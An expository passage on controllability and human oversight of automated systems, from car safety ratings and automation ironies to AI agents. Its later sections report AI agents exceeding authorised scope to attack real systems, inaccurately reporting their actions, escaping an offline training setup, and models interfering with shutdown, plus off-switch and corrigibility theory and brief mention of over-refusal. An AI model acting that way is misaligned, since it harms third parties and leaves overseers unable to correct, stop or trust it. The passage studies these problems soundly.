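The rating, called an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), runs from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, worked through an example for the US road safety agency, NHTSA. The system steers a car to keep it in its lane, and the hazard is that it steers too little and the car leaves the lane. The analysts first chose a situation in which the car is travelling at 100 to 130 kilometres per hour on a divided highway and the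 driver has stopped paying attention. They then chose a likely crash, into a rigid object beside the road.

Such a crash could be fatal, so its severity was S3, the highest class. Cars spend more than 10 per cent of their operating time in this situation, so exposure was E4, also the highest. An inattentive driver would find it difficult or impossible to recover in time, so controllability was C3. The standard's table gives ASIL D for this combination. (The table amounts to adding the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, while anything lower requires only ordinary quality management.)

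If the analysts had expected at least 90 per cent of drivers to recover, the rating would have been C for the same machine. They considered inattentive drivers separately because they regarded inattention as foreseeable misuse. They found no clear guidance on rating highly automated cars, some of which might have no steering wheel, and assigned C3 to all of them.

*Agonising Over ASILS* (2018), a paper from the electric-motor company Protean Electric, describes controllability as the critical factor in the rating but says it is unclear how engineers should gather evidence for the class they choose. One way is to create the malfunction on a test track and count how many volunteers cope. If 20 out of 20 succeed, this shows with 95 per cent confidence only that at least 86 per cent of similar drivers would. Showing at least 90 per cent with the same confidence would take 29 successes with no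 failures, and 99 per cent would take 299. Volunteers who expect something to go wrong may also do better than drivers caught by surprise on the road.

### Bainbridge and the ironies of automation

In supervisory control, a computer does the moment-to-moment work while a person sets its goals, monitors it and takes over if necessary. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that this arrangement can leave the operator with a task that only someone already controlling the process can do.

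She was writing mainly about industrial plants. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a computer may perform like a beginner. But operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

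Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who takes over suddenly has to act before building up this knowledge. The automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so the operator sees no trend beforehand.

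Monitoring is a difficult job. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could keep watching a display for no more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can detect abnormal readings, but somebody then has to notice if the alarm fails. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator may have no good way to tell when one of those decisions is wrong.

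Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, describe the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its navigation system lost the satellite signal and began estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading. The electronic chart continued to show the ship on course, and for over 24 hours the crew did not notice the growing error, although lights on the shore and changes in the colour of the water were evidence of it. In Kalman's terms, the chart did not let the crew observe the ship's true position, though they could have steered away at any time.

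Bainbridge's remedies included letting operators control the process by hand for part of each shift, or giving them regular practice on simulators. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching operators general strategies for handling them. Where a failure leaves only seconds to respond, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. She also suggested that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

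The FAA design standard of 2003 forbids systems to rely so heavily on automation, or on skills that automation has eroded, that people can no longer recover safely from an emergency. Under the standard, automation should also not be able to overrule its users, except when they have too little time to decide. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) looked for Bainbridge's ironies in three fields that depend on complex technology and found that they persisted.

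*The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects to treating variation in how people work as a liability. It argues that training, procedures and automation would seldom work without people's ability to adapt. This is consistent with Leveson's examples of operators who prevented accidents by departing from a faulty procedure. But adaptability helps only if the operator understands the situation, and Bainbridge argued that automation can take away the experience that builds this understanding.

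### How quickly drivers take over

Many cars can now steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment Of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, explain that taking over is harder than ordinary driving because the driver may not know which automated functions are still working, or that the automation has been correcting for worn tyres or a pull to one side. They cite simulator experiments in which drivers braked 0.8 to 1.5 seconds later than usual after less than an hour of automated driving. Other studies they review suggest that a distracted driver can begin to steer about 0.7 seconds after a warning but may need around 10 seconds to refocus on the road. At 120 kilometres per hour, a car travels 23 metres in 0.7 seconds and over 330 metres in 10 seconds.

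The time a driver takes to resume control from an automated car depends heavily on how urgent the situation is. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 people to resume control of a simulated car at 70 miles per hour when there was no emergency. With no other task, they took between about 2 and 26 seconds, with a median of 4.6. When they had been reading, the median rose to 6.1 seconds. In a meta-analysis of 129 studies, Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they had been holding a phone or tablet. Many drivers take much longer than the average, so it is a poor basis for deciding how much warning to give.

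Drivers who respond quickly may also respond poorly. Christian Gold and colleagues (2013) gave simulator drivers either 5 or 7 seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with less time reacted sooner but generally made worse manoeuvres. In another simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane after automation switched off. Drivers can therefore have both hands on the wheel long before they are driving normally again.

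Trent Victor and colleagues (2018) tested whether keeping drivers attentive would prevent such problems. Drivers on a test track supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes. The vehicle in front then moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag, which the automation would not avoid. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers hit the object while looking at it. The researchers concluded that many drivers had expected the car to deal with it.

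So only 72 per cent avoided a collision, well short of the 90 per cent required for class C2. The experiment involved one car and one kind of surprise, so it does not determine the class of every lane-keeping or braking failure. But it shows that watching the driver's eyes and hands is not enough to establish that the driver will intervene. Most of the other results come from simulators, where a late response hurts nobody, so drivers on the road may behave somewhat differently.

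### Transferring control under ISO/IEC TS 8200

The two conditions in ISO/IEC TS 8200, that a system shows its state and carries out instructions, resemble observability and controllability. But the specification concerns a small number of meaningful states rather than every possible combination of numerical values. A lift's states might include "moving", "stopped at a floor" and "stopped between floors". Designers should ensure that qualified people can observe each state and that each lasts long enough to test.

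A change from one state to another is a state transition. Designers also classify states as safe or unsafe, and treat any uncertain state as unsafe. If a system cannot receive or carry out feasible instructions, it is in an "out of control state". A lift with a broken communications link would be in this state even if it were running normally.

Controllers act through *control points*, such as switches or functions in a program. Transfer of control means handing these points from one controller to another. When a technician takes over a lift from the building's computer, for example, the technician has to engage the controls and the computer has to disengage from them. If the computer disengages before the technician engages, nobody is in control for a while, and if it disengages too late, the two may give conflicting instructions. Becker and colleagues identified the first hazard in cars,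 where a lane-keeping system that switches off because the driver is inattentive may leave nobody steering.

Under the specification, designers should reduce uncertainty on both sides of a transfer of control. The technician may not know whether the lift has accepted a command, and the computer may not detect whether the technician is ready. Designers should also consider the time, energy and materials that control requires, as well as its effects on the surroundings. Stopping a lift between floors may take one press of a button but trap eight people. The time and effort of fetching a technician to take over count separately. Ideally, a transfer stays within "reasonable" limits of time, space, energy and complexity. The buyer has to define "reasonable", preferably with a time limit in seconds.

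TS 8200 describes controllability as a technical prerequisite for human oversight. A system can therefore meet the conditions for controllability even when no suitable person is available to oversee it.

### Human oversight in Article 14

Article 14 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These systems include those that rank job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. Oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider may build them into the system or identify them for the organisation using it to carry out.

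As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, detect unexpected behaviour, and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. They must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A separate article requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

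Article 14 requires more than an off switch. A recruiter who can reject an AI system's ranking but does not know when it is likely to be wrong would not meet the requirement. However, Article 14 does not specify what share of errors an overseer must catch, or how quickly.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a police list. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with an exception for some law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses. As with redundant engines, the benefit depends on whether the two people's errors are independent. If each person wrongly accepts one false match in ten, both might accept only one in 100 when their errors are independent, but close to one in ten when they rely on the same misleading confidence score from the machine.

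### Meaningful human control

Some people think that having a person at the controls is neither sufficient for human control nor always necessary. The phrase "meaningful human control" became common in debates about autonomous weapons, where critics objected that a soldier who approves targets without the time or information to judge them has little real control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), proposed a philosophical account of the idea. It draws on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if it comes from their own decision-making and that decision-making responds to reasons.

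Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of its designers and users, and to the relevant facts of its situation. The *tracing* condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one designer or user who understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

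The time lock on a bank vault shows how this differs from intervenability. During a robbery, the lock tracks the managers' reasons by staying shut. If an employee is trapped inside, the managers have a strong reason to open the vault, but the lock still stays shut, so tracking fails. Tracing depends on whether somebody who chose or installed the lock understood both possibilities. A person who can press a button but lacks this kind of understanding does not satisfy the tracing condition.

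The account is useful because, under it, the last person to touch a machine does not automatically count as being in control of it. A driver who has too little time to take over may be legally responsible for a crash despite having had very little control. The main difficulty is that there is no agreed way to measure the two conditions. Designers and users may also have conflicting reasons, and somebody has to decide which count. Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tried to make the account more practical by proposing four properties that developers should aim for. One is that a person's ability and authority to control the system should match their responsibility. This property could at least be tested, for example by measuring whether the people responsible for a car can stop it in time.

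### Green's objection and the replies to it

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies on human oversight and argues that they assume abilities people mostly lack. In the experiments he reviews, people often struggle to tell when an algorithm is wrong and may override good advice as well as bad. Requiring oversight can therefore make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable while giving the public little protection. It can also shift blame to the employee who approved the output, away from the officials who bought the system and the company that made it.

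Green proposes that a government agency must first justify using an algorithm at all. It must then provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit the plan to democratic review. This would require validating the whole arrangement, including the overseer.

Article 14 requires providers to design AI systems that people can oversee, rather than simply assuming that people can do so, and it specifically mentions automation bias. But a provider could still comply on paper with a warning about bias and a screen of explanations. In Victor's study, over a quarter of the drivers crashed despite reminders to supervise the car.

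Another reply is that people sometimes catch a machine's errors. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decided which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. An algorithm gave them risk scores, and a technical fault made some scores wrong. The workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had their own information from the calls and records, and they made these decisions every day. The operators Bainbridge described often had neither advantage, so the study suggests conditions under which oversight can work but doesn't show that it usually does.

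Johann Laux (2023) accepts that human overseers may be incompetent or biased, but unlike critics who would rely on them less, he recommends building distrust of them into the surrounding institutions, for example through limited terms of office, group decisions and a second level of oversight. Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) list what an individual overseer needs: enough power to affect the system, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. The first two are close to controllability and observability, while the other two concern the person, whom Kalman's equations do not model.

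These proposals are compatible with Green's demand for evidence, and he is right that the organisation introducing the system should have to supply it. A trial would need to include deliberate errors, because an overseer who approves a thousand correct outputs has not shown that they would notice a wrong one. By the same arithmetic as for the drivers, catching 29 planted errors out of 29 would show with 95 per cent confidence that the overseer catches at least 90 per cent of errors of that kind. Planting the errors late in a shift and without warning would be best, since few people are as attentive after hours of correct outputs as they are at the start.

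## Controllability of machine learning systems

Calling a learned system controllable may mean that people can get the output they want from it, that it stays within the scope they authorised, or that they can halt or correct it. For example, an employee who asks an AI agent to free up space on a shared disk may want it to delete last year's video files, leave her colleagues' folders alone and stop if she notices a mistake. The agent could meet one of these requirements and fail another. It could delete the right files but read private ones along the way, or stay in her folder but ignore an order to stop.

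### Getting the desired output

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, asked control theory's question, whether suitable inputs exist, about language models. They treated a passage of text as the state and a prompt placed in front of it as the input. A text fragment is *reachable* from a passage if some prompt makes it the model's most probable next fragment. For a collection of passages x and target fragments y, a model is k-ε controllable if

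P(no prompt of at most k fragments makes y follow x) ≤ ε

The researchers took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia and searched for prompts of up to ten fragments that would make a model produce a chosen next fragment. When the target was the passage's true next fragment, they succeeded over 97 per cent of the time in all three models they tested. For targets among a model's 75 most probable next fragments, they succeeded at least 85 per cent of the time. When they chose targets evenly from the most to the least probable, the success rate for Falcon-7b fell to 46 per cent. Even so, prompts of four fragments or fewer were sometimes enough to make one of the least probable fragments the most probable. All these percentages are lower limits, since the search may have missed prompts that work.

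These results provide little evidence about whether a person can control the model. The search program must be given the target output in advance, but someone who asks a chatbot when the Titanic sank cannot look for a prompt that produces "1912" without already knowing the answer. The program also uses the model's internal calculations, which most users cannot see, and the prompts it finds may not make sense to a reader. The experiments covered only one fragment of output, but an answer may contain hundreds.

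Reachability isn't always desirable either, because developers want some outputs to be unreachable. The search method for the longer prompts came from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model produce material its developers trained it not to produce.

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that a person might actually write. It distinguishes reachability, which concerns one starting point, from controllability, which requires the same outputs to be reachable from every starting point. It also tests calibration, which is how well the output matches the request. A heater with a scrambled dial could reach every temperature but still be poorly calibrated, giving 25 degrees when its owner sets it to 18.

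Their method needs no knowledge of the model's workings. Suppose that we divide a story's formality into N bands, and that random requests produce a certain band with probability at least p. The chance of missing that band in m attempts is at most (1 − p)^m, so the chance of missing any such band is at most N(1 − p)^m. To keep this below δ, we need

m ≥ ln(δ/N)/ln(1 − p)

With ten bands, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, 104 attempts are enough. If a band never appears in those attempts, we can be 95 per cent confident that these requests produce it less than one time in 20. To estimate controllability, the researchers repeat the procedure from many opening messages and keep only the bands that appear in every repetition.

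Cheng and colleagues asked three small language models for stories with a formality between 0 and 1. After each attempt, they told the model the requested score, the score it had achieved, and whether the story was too formal or too informal. Without examples, none of the models could cover the whole range within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could do so from at least 90 per cent of openings, but SmolLM3-3B could not. Even with this feedback, the models often overshot. Without examples, a larger Qwen model with 14 billion parameters still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for choosing at random.

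Controllability depended heavily on the task. Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing odd or even numbers on request. The best image generator tested was typically off by 3.5 objects when asked for pictures of up to 20 objects. The guarantees apply only to the requests, openings and scoring method the experimenter chose. Large commercial models may do better than the small ones tested.

### Side effects of a request

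A model can make the requested change along with unwanted ones. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measured this in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* by asking models to rewrite texts. They scored each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length.

Suppose that a user wants an email to be 0.4 more formal and otherwise unchanged. The model makes it 0.3 more formal but also 0.4 longer. The total error is the distance between the request and the result:

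√(0.1² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.41

Miscalibration is the shortfall divided by the requested change, 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The side-effect score is the unwanted movement divided by the total movement, 0.4/√(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.8, so most of the model's change to the email in this example was not what the user had asked for.

Llama 3.3, the largest model in the study, had a median error of 0.45, compared with 0.77 for choosing levels at random, and a median side-effect score of 0.72. Generating many rewrites and keeping the most accurate one helped, but rewording the request, for instance by adding that nothing else should change, did not. The models could therefore produce accurate rewrites, but to get them, users would need a program to measure every candidate and would have to pay for the discarded ones.

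Developers can also intervene inside the model through *activation steering*, which changes the numbers the model computes internally while it generates text. A common method is to find the average difference between these numbers for texts with and without some trait, such as politeness, and then add a multiple of that difference. Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, show that popular methods of this kind are equivalent to proportional controllers, which correct in proportion to the current error. A heater that works this way can settle slightly below its target, because its output shrinks as the room warms up. Engineers usually add terms for the accumulated past error and for how fast the error is changing. Nguyen and colleagues added the same terms to activation steering and report more reliable results.

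*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) treats the model's successive layers as moments in time. It approximates each layer with a linear equation, calculates corrections from feedback, and derives a limit on how far the internal numbers can end up from their target. This guarantee covers the internal numbers, not the text the user reads. Whether an answer becomes more truthful depends on how well the chosen numbers represent truthfulness. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works better when the differences between pairs of examples point in a similar direction, which they do for some behaviours but not for others.

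*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) compares 23 methods of control on two versions of Google's Gemma 2, both released in 2024, using up to 500 target concepts. No form of activation steering expressed the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt without also causing more damage elsewhere, such as less fluent text or worse performance on other tasks. Stronger steering generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects. Steering has the advantage of adjustable strength, but prompting was the better method overall for these two models.

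### Following instructions and staying within scope

Leading models now follow nearly all the instructions in older, single-request tests, but they do much worse when requirements build up over a conversation. In *ComplexIF* (2026), models met only 37.5 per cent of the requirements that a program could check, which were mostly about format. They met 90.6 per cent of those that called for judgement, such as keeping to a persona. Even at that rate, a model would meet ten such requirements together only 37 per cent of the time if failures were independent. Another benchmark, *LIFT* (2026), found that the best models rarely failed on document structure or the number of emoji but differed widely on lists, tables and code. Models with similar averages failed at different things, so a buyer cannot tell from an average which instructions a model will ignore.

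An agent's authorised scope also includes limits that its user did not state, such as not opening colleagues' payslips. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes four ways of exceeding authorisation: using data outside the permitted set, using tools that the user did not allow, expanding the objective, and continuing after the permitted time. In every test task, some unauthorised actions would be useful, but the agent can finish without them. One arrangement, in which separate components plan and execute the work, exceeded its authorisation less often but also completed far fewer tasks properly. A scope score means little without a completion score, because an agent that does nothing never exceeds its scope.

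The result of a task does not show whether an agent stayed within its scope. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests agents on security tasks in which they may attack some computers but not others. An agent might attack a forbidden computer, find nothing there and then solve the task legitimately, so a second program reads the complete record of the agent's actions. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a prompt listing the permitted actions tests whether the agent can match its actions to a list, not whether it can work out the limits for itself, as it would often have to at work.

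An agent that is unsure of its authority can ask, but according to *DelegationBench* (2026), models ask less often while carrying out a task than their judgements about the same situations would suggest. A questionnaire about permissions would therefore make them look more cautious than they are. The paper also cites studies in which models made the opposite error, often refusing authorised work because it looked risky. Asking too often wastes the employee's time, whereas asking too rarely can cause her colleagues to lose files.

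### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents left a cybersecurity test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, they were still trying to complete their assignment. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the incident involved more than 1,000 agents and that OpenAI has also disclosed inappropriate interactions with American and Australian government websites.

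Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran tests in which agents had to attack simulated networks. The agents had access to the real internet to download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, they took unapproved actions online, some aimed at real people and organisations. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026) attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, the attempts failed and caused no known harm, and it is unclear how far the model recognised that the people were real.

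It is debatable whether these agents disobeyed an instruction. OpenAI notes that the prompt listed the networks they could attack and several they could not, but not what they could use the internet for. AISI accepts that this may have contributed to the behaviour, which it calls "possible, sustained, and new". Still, a human tester with a list of permitted targets would not conclude that they could also attack strangers.

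AISI's tests of another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, suggest that vague instructions are only part of the explanation. The outside world was also simulated in these tests. Astra completed an unapproved attack through other people's software in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which had fewer runs. Eastern Eye reports that Astra sometimes continued after being told that anything not listed was out of bounds. In some runs it acknowledged in its written reasoning that an action was outside the scope, then justified it as harmless or not expressly forbidden. AISI had switched off OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation.

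In a different simulation, the two models rank the other way round. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article from the software security company Socket, reports 34 serious warnings for Astra over 54,218 tasks, or about six per 10,000, and 73 for Sol. The two results could both be right, because how often a model oversteps depends on its operational profile, as its failure rate does. Socket's result is more relevant to a company that wants help with everyday programming, and the earlier result is more of a concern for one that wants to test its own defences.

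On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be working offline during training reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The company then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had further safeguards. Because people stopped the run, the system was controllable in the ISO/IEC sense, which sets no time limit. Whether they stopped it soon enough depends on what the agent could have done in those hours.

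On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October and which is a later model than the one in the training incident. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope or for reporting its work to the user. It sometimes went ahead without asking for permission, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. ISO/IEC's specification requires a controllable system to show its state. Inaccurate reports make it worse when a model exceeds its scope, because a user who reads that a task went as planned has no reason to intervene.

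The new model was also better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. This is plausible, since looking for a way around an obstacle helps when the obstacle is a software bug but does harm when it is a missing permission. However, an agent that could distinguish bugs from prohibitions more accurately could be both more persistent with bugs and more obedient to prohibitions.

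### The off-switch game

A system that oversteps its limits is less dangerous if people can switch it off. But a capable system might interfere with its off switch, even if nobody designed it to preserve itself, because it cannot complete its task once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would have a reason to leave the switch alone.

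In the game, the robot wants whatever is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can carry out a plan immediately, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the human decide whether to switch it off. Suppose that the plan is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and that the human knows which:

| Robot's choice | If the plan is good (0.6) | If the plan is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
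|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to an error-free human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring to the human is best for the robot because the human blocks its plan only when the plan is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot never loses by deferring to a human who never errs, and that it strictly gains if it thinks its plan could be either good or bad.

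Now suppose that the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This falls to 2 when e = 0.4, so if the human errs more than 40 per cent of the time, the robot does better by ignoring the switch. More generally, if the plan is good with probability g, and g is above one half, deferring beats acting only if e is less than 1 − g, which means the human must err less often than the robot would by always going ahead. When g is 0.99, the robot does better by ignoring a human who errs 2 per cent of the time.

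Sometimes a robot should not defer to a human. "The Off-Switch Game" gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery alone, which should not offer the child an off switch. But the robot decides whether to defer using its own estimate of how likely its plan is to be good, and that estimate may be wrong. Suppose a good plan is worth 10, a bad one −10, and switching off 0. The robot is 99 per cent sure of a plan that is good only 60 per cent of the time, and the human errs 5 per cent of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 9.4, so it acts. The true values are 2 and 5.5. An overconfident robot therefore overrides people when it most needs correction, so this kind of control requires the robot's confidence to be well calibrated.

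In the original paper's model of human error, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. That is doubtful in emergencies, when operators may have little time and out-of-date skills. Later papers vary the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) stresses that a robot can also be too uncertain and ask so often that it is of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) allows for a human with limited reasoning. All these papers assume that the robot is trying to do what is best for the human. This is a large assumption for a language model, because its developers shape its behaviour through training and cannot simply write that aim into it.

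### Corrigibility

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues call a system *corrigible* if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down, even though most goals give it a reason to resist. They ask whether designers could add this property to a system with a fixed goal.

If finishing a task is worth 10 to an agent and being shut down is worth 0, the agent has an incentive to disable its off switch. The designer could add a reward for being shut down. If the reward is 8, the agent still does better by finishing. If it is 12, the agent does better by being shut down, so it has an incentive to press the switch itself or frighten someone into pressing it. Only a reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives, and the designer would have to keep adjusting it as the expected value of the task changed.

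Even then, the agent is indifferent to the switch. It has no reason to disable it, but no reason to repair it either, and will let it break if maintaining it takes any effort. Soares and colleagues also wanted a corrigible agent not to deceive its operators, and to make any new systems it built corrigible too. They found no proposal that met all their requirements. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid indifference by having the robot treat a press of the switch as evidence that its plan was bad. This gives the robot a reason to keep the switch working, but it loses that reason when it becomes certain whether the plan is good.

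### What shutdown tests show

Researchers have tested whether existing models resist being shut down. In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation that studies AI risks, gave models a series of simple mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models interfered with the shutdown. OpenAI's o3 did so in 7 of 100 runs even though it had been instructed to allow it.

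Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that the models had probably received conflicting instructions, since they were also supposed to complete all the problems. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting it. Palisade then ran further experiments with clearer instructions, and several models still sometimes interfered with the shutdown. How often they did so depended heavily on the wording of the instruction and where it appeared in the prompt.

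Rajamanoharan and Nanda's result is good evidence against reading the first experiment as a sign that models want to survive. A model that has learned to finish tasks would do the same thing without any such wish. For controllability, though, the motive matters less than how often the machine fails to stop. An operator who presses stop needs it to stop, even if the instructions were badly worded. The sensitivity to wording suggests an easy improvement, but it also means that we can learn little from a test with one set of instructions about how the machine will behave with another.

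These tests also used a switch that the model could tamper with. If an operator can cut the power or end the program from a separate computer that the model cannot reach, shutdown does not require the model's cooperation. This is a much better design. It is enough as long as the model cannot reach the other computer, and the incidents of 2026 are a reason to check that carefully.

### Yampolskiy's argument

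Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that no design will be enough to control sufficiently advanced AI. He accepts that simple systems are controllable, and says that a noughts and crosses program can be fully verified and safe. He focuses on self-improving superintelligence, which he regards as the hardest case.

He distinguishes four kinds of control using a self-driving car whose passenger says, "Please stop the car!"

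| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, such as the hard shoulder |
| Aligned | Infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop |
| Delegated | Waits for no order and stops at a gym, because it judges that the passenger would benefit from exercise |

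A car under explicit control will obey even a disastrous order, while under delegated control it may look after the passenger well, but the passenger is no longer in charge. Yampolskiy concludes that people can keep control or hand it to the AI, but that "neither option provides control and safety". He thinks the best we can hope for is *safer* AI, which is not enough when human survival is at stake, because in that context "there is no such thing as partial safety".

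The car example gives good reason to doubt this dilemma. Under implicit control, the car stops on the hard shoulder within a minute or so of the passenger's request, without being hit from behind. The hard shoulder is not perfectly safe, and occasionally a passenger needs the car to stop at once. But the passenger still has a good deal of both control and safety, and calling this car uncontrollable would put it in the same class as a car with no brakes.

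Yampolskiy is right that nobody has proved that people can control a superintelligence, but nobody has proved that they can't, either. He fairly quotes researchers who make this point, including Paul Christiano, who says that an early failure to solve a problem is weak evidence that it is impossible. One proof that Yampolskiy reproduces is roughly that even if somebody built a demonstrably safe AI, somebody else could remove its safety features and distribute the result. This shows that one safe system would not make every system safe, but it doesn't show that the original system was uncontrollable.

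Yampolskiy's choice of the hardest case, a self-improving superintelligence, also limits what he can conclude. A method that controlled such a system might well work on weaker ones, but failing to find such a method does not settle whether people can control weaker systems, including the agents that companies use now. He leaves that question for later work.

The step from "no complete guarantee" to "uncontrollable" depends mainly on the claim about partial safety. Suppose people have a 1 per cent chance each year of permanently losing control of a system. Over a century, the chance is 63 per cent. If the yearly chance is one in a million, the chance over a century is about 0.01 per cent. Neither system has a complete guarantee, and nor does any airliner, but it would be odd to say that the second system is no safer than the first because both could end in catastrophe.

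Yampolskiy has a better reply to the airliner comparison than to the arithmetic. Engineers made airliners safe partly by investigating accidents, and he thinks people may get only one chance with a superintelligence. If so, a developer who claimed a rate of one in a million could not establish it from experience and would need other evidence. Failures of weaker systems provide a little evidence. For example, OpenAI once took about two and a half hours to stop a training run after an alert, and it can try to shorten that delay before it trains a system that could do more damage in the same time.

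## How the three requirements depend on and conflict with one another

Making a system more reliable can make it harder to supervise, even though engineers may expect it to become more predictable and easier to control. Safety assessments sometimes count on one property to make up for weakness in another, as Boeing's did for the 737 MAX, two of which crashed.

### Control without a forecast

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* quotes the claim that "predictability is a prerequisite for effective human control of artificial intelligence". The argument is roughly that a person in control needs to know what the machine would otherwise do in order to choose the right action.

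Controlling a system requires predicting the effects of one's commands, but not everything else that might happen. A thermostat can correct a disturbance that nobody foresaw. Its designer relies only on the prediction that heating will warm the room, because feedback would make matters worse if the same command sometimes cooled it. Similarly, someone who presses a stop button need not know what the machine was about to do, but does need to know that stopping is safer than carrying on, as it usually is for a lift but not for an aircraft in flight.

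Forecasts matter more when people react slowly compared with the machine. Suppose an automated forklift travels at 2 metres per second, its supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to notice a wrong turn and press stop, and the forklift needs another metre to brake. It travels 4 metres before stopping. If it turns towards a shelf 3 metres away, it will hit the shelf unless the supervisor sees the turn coming at least half a second beforehand. At 1 metre per second, it would stop within about 1.75 metres, so the supervisor could wait until it turned and still stop it in time.

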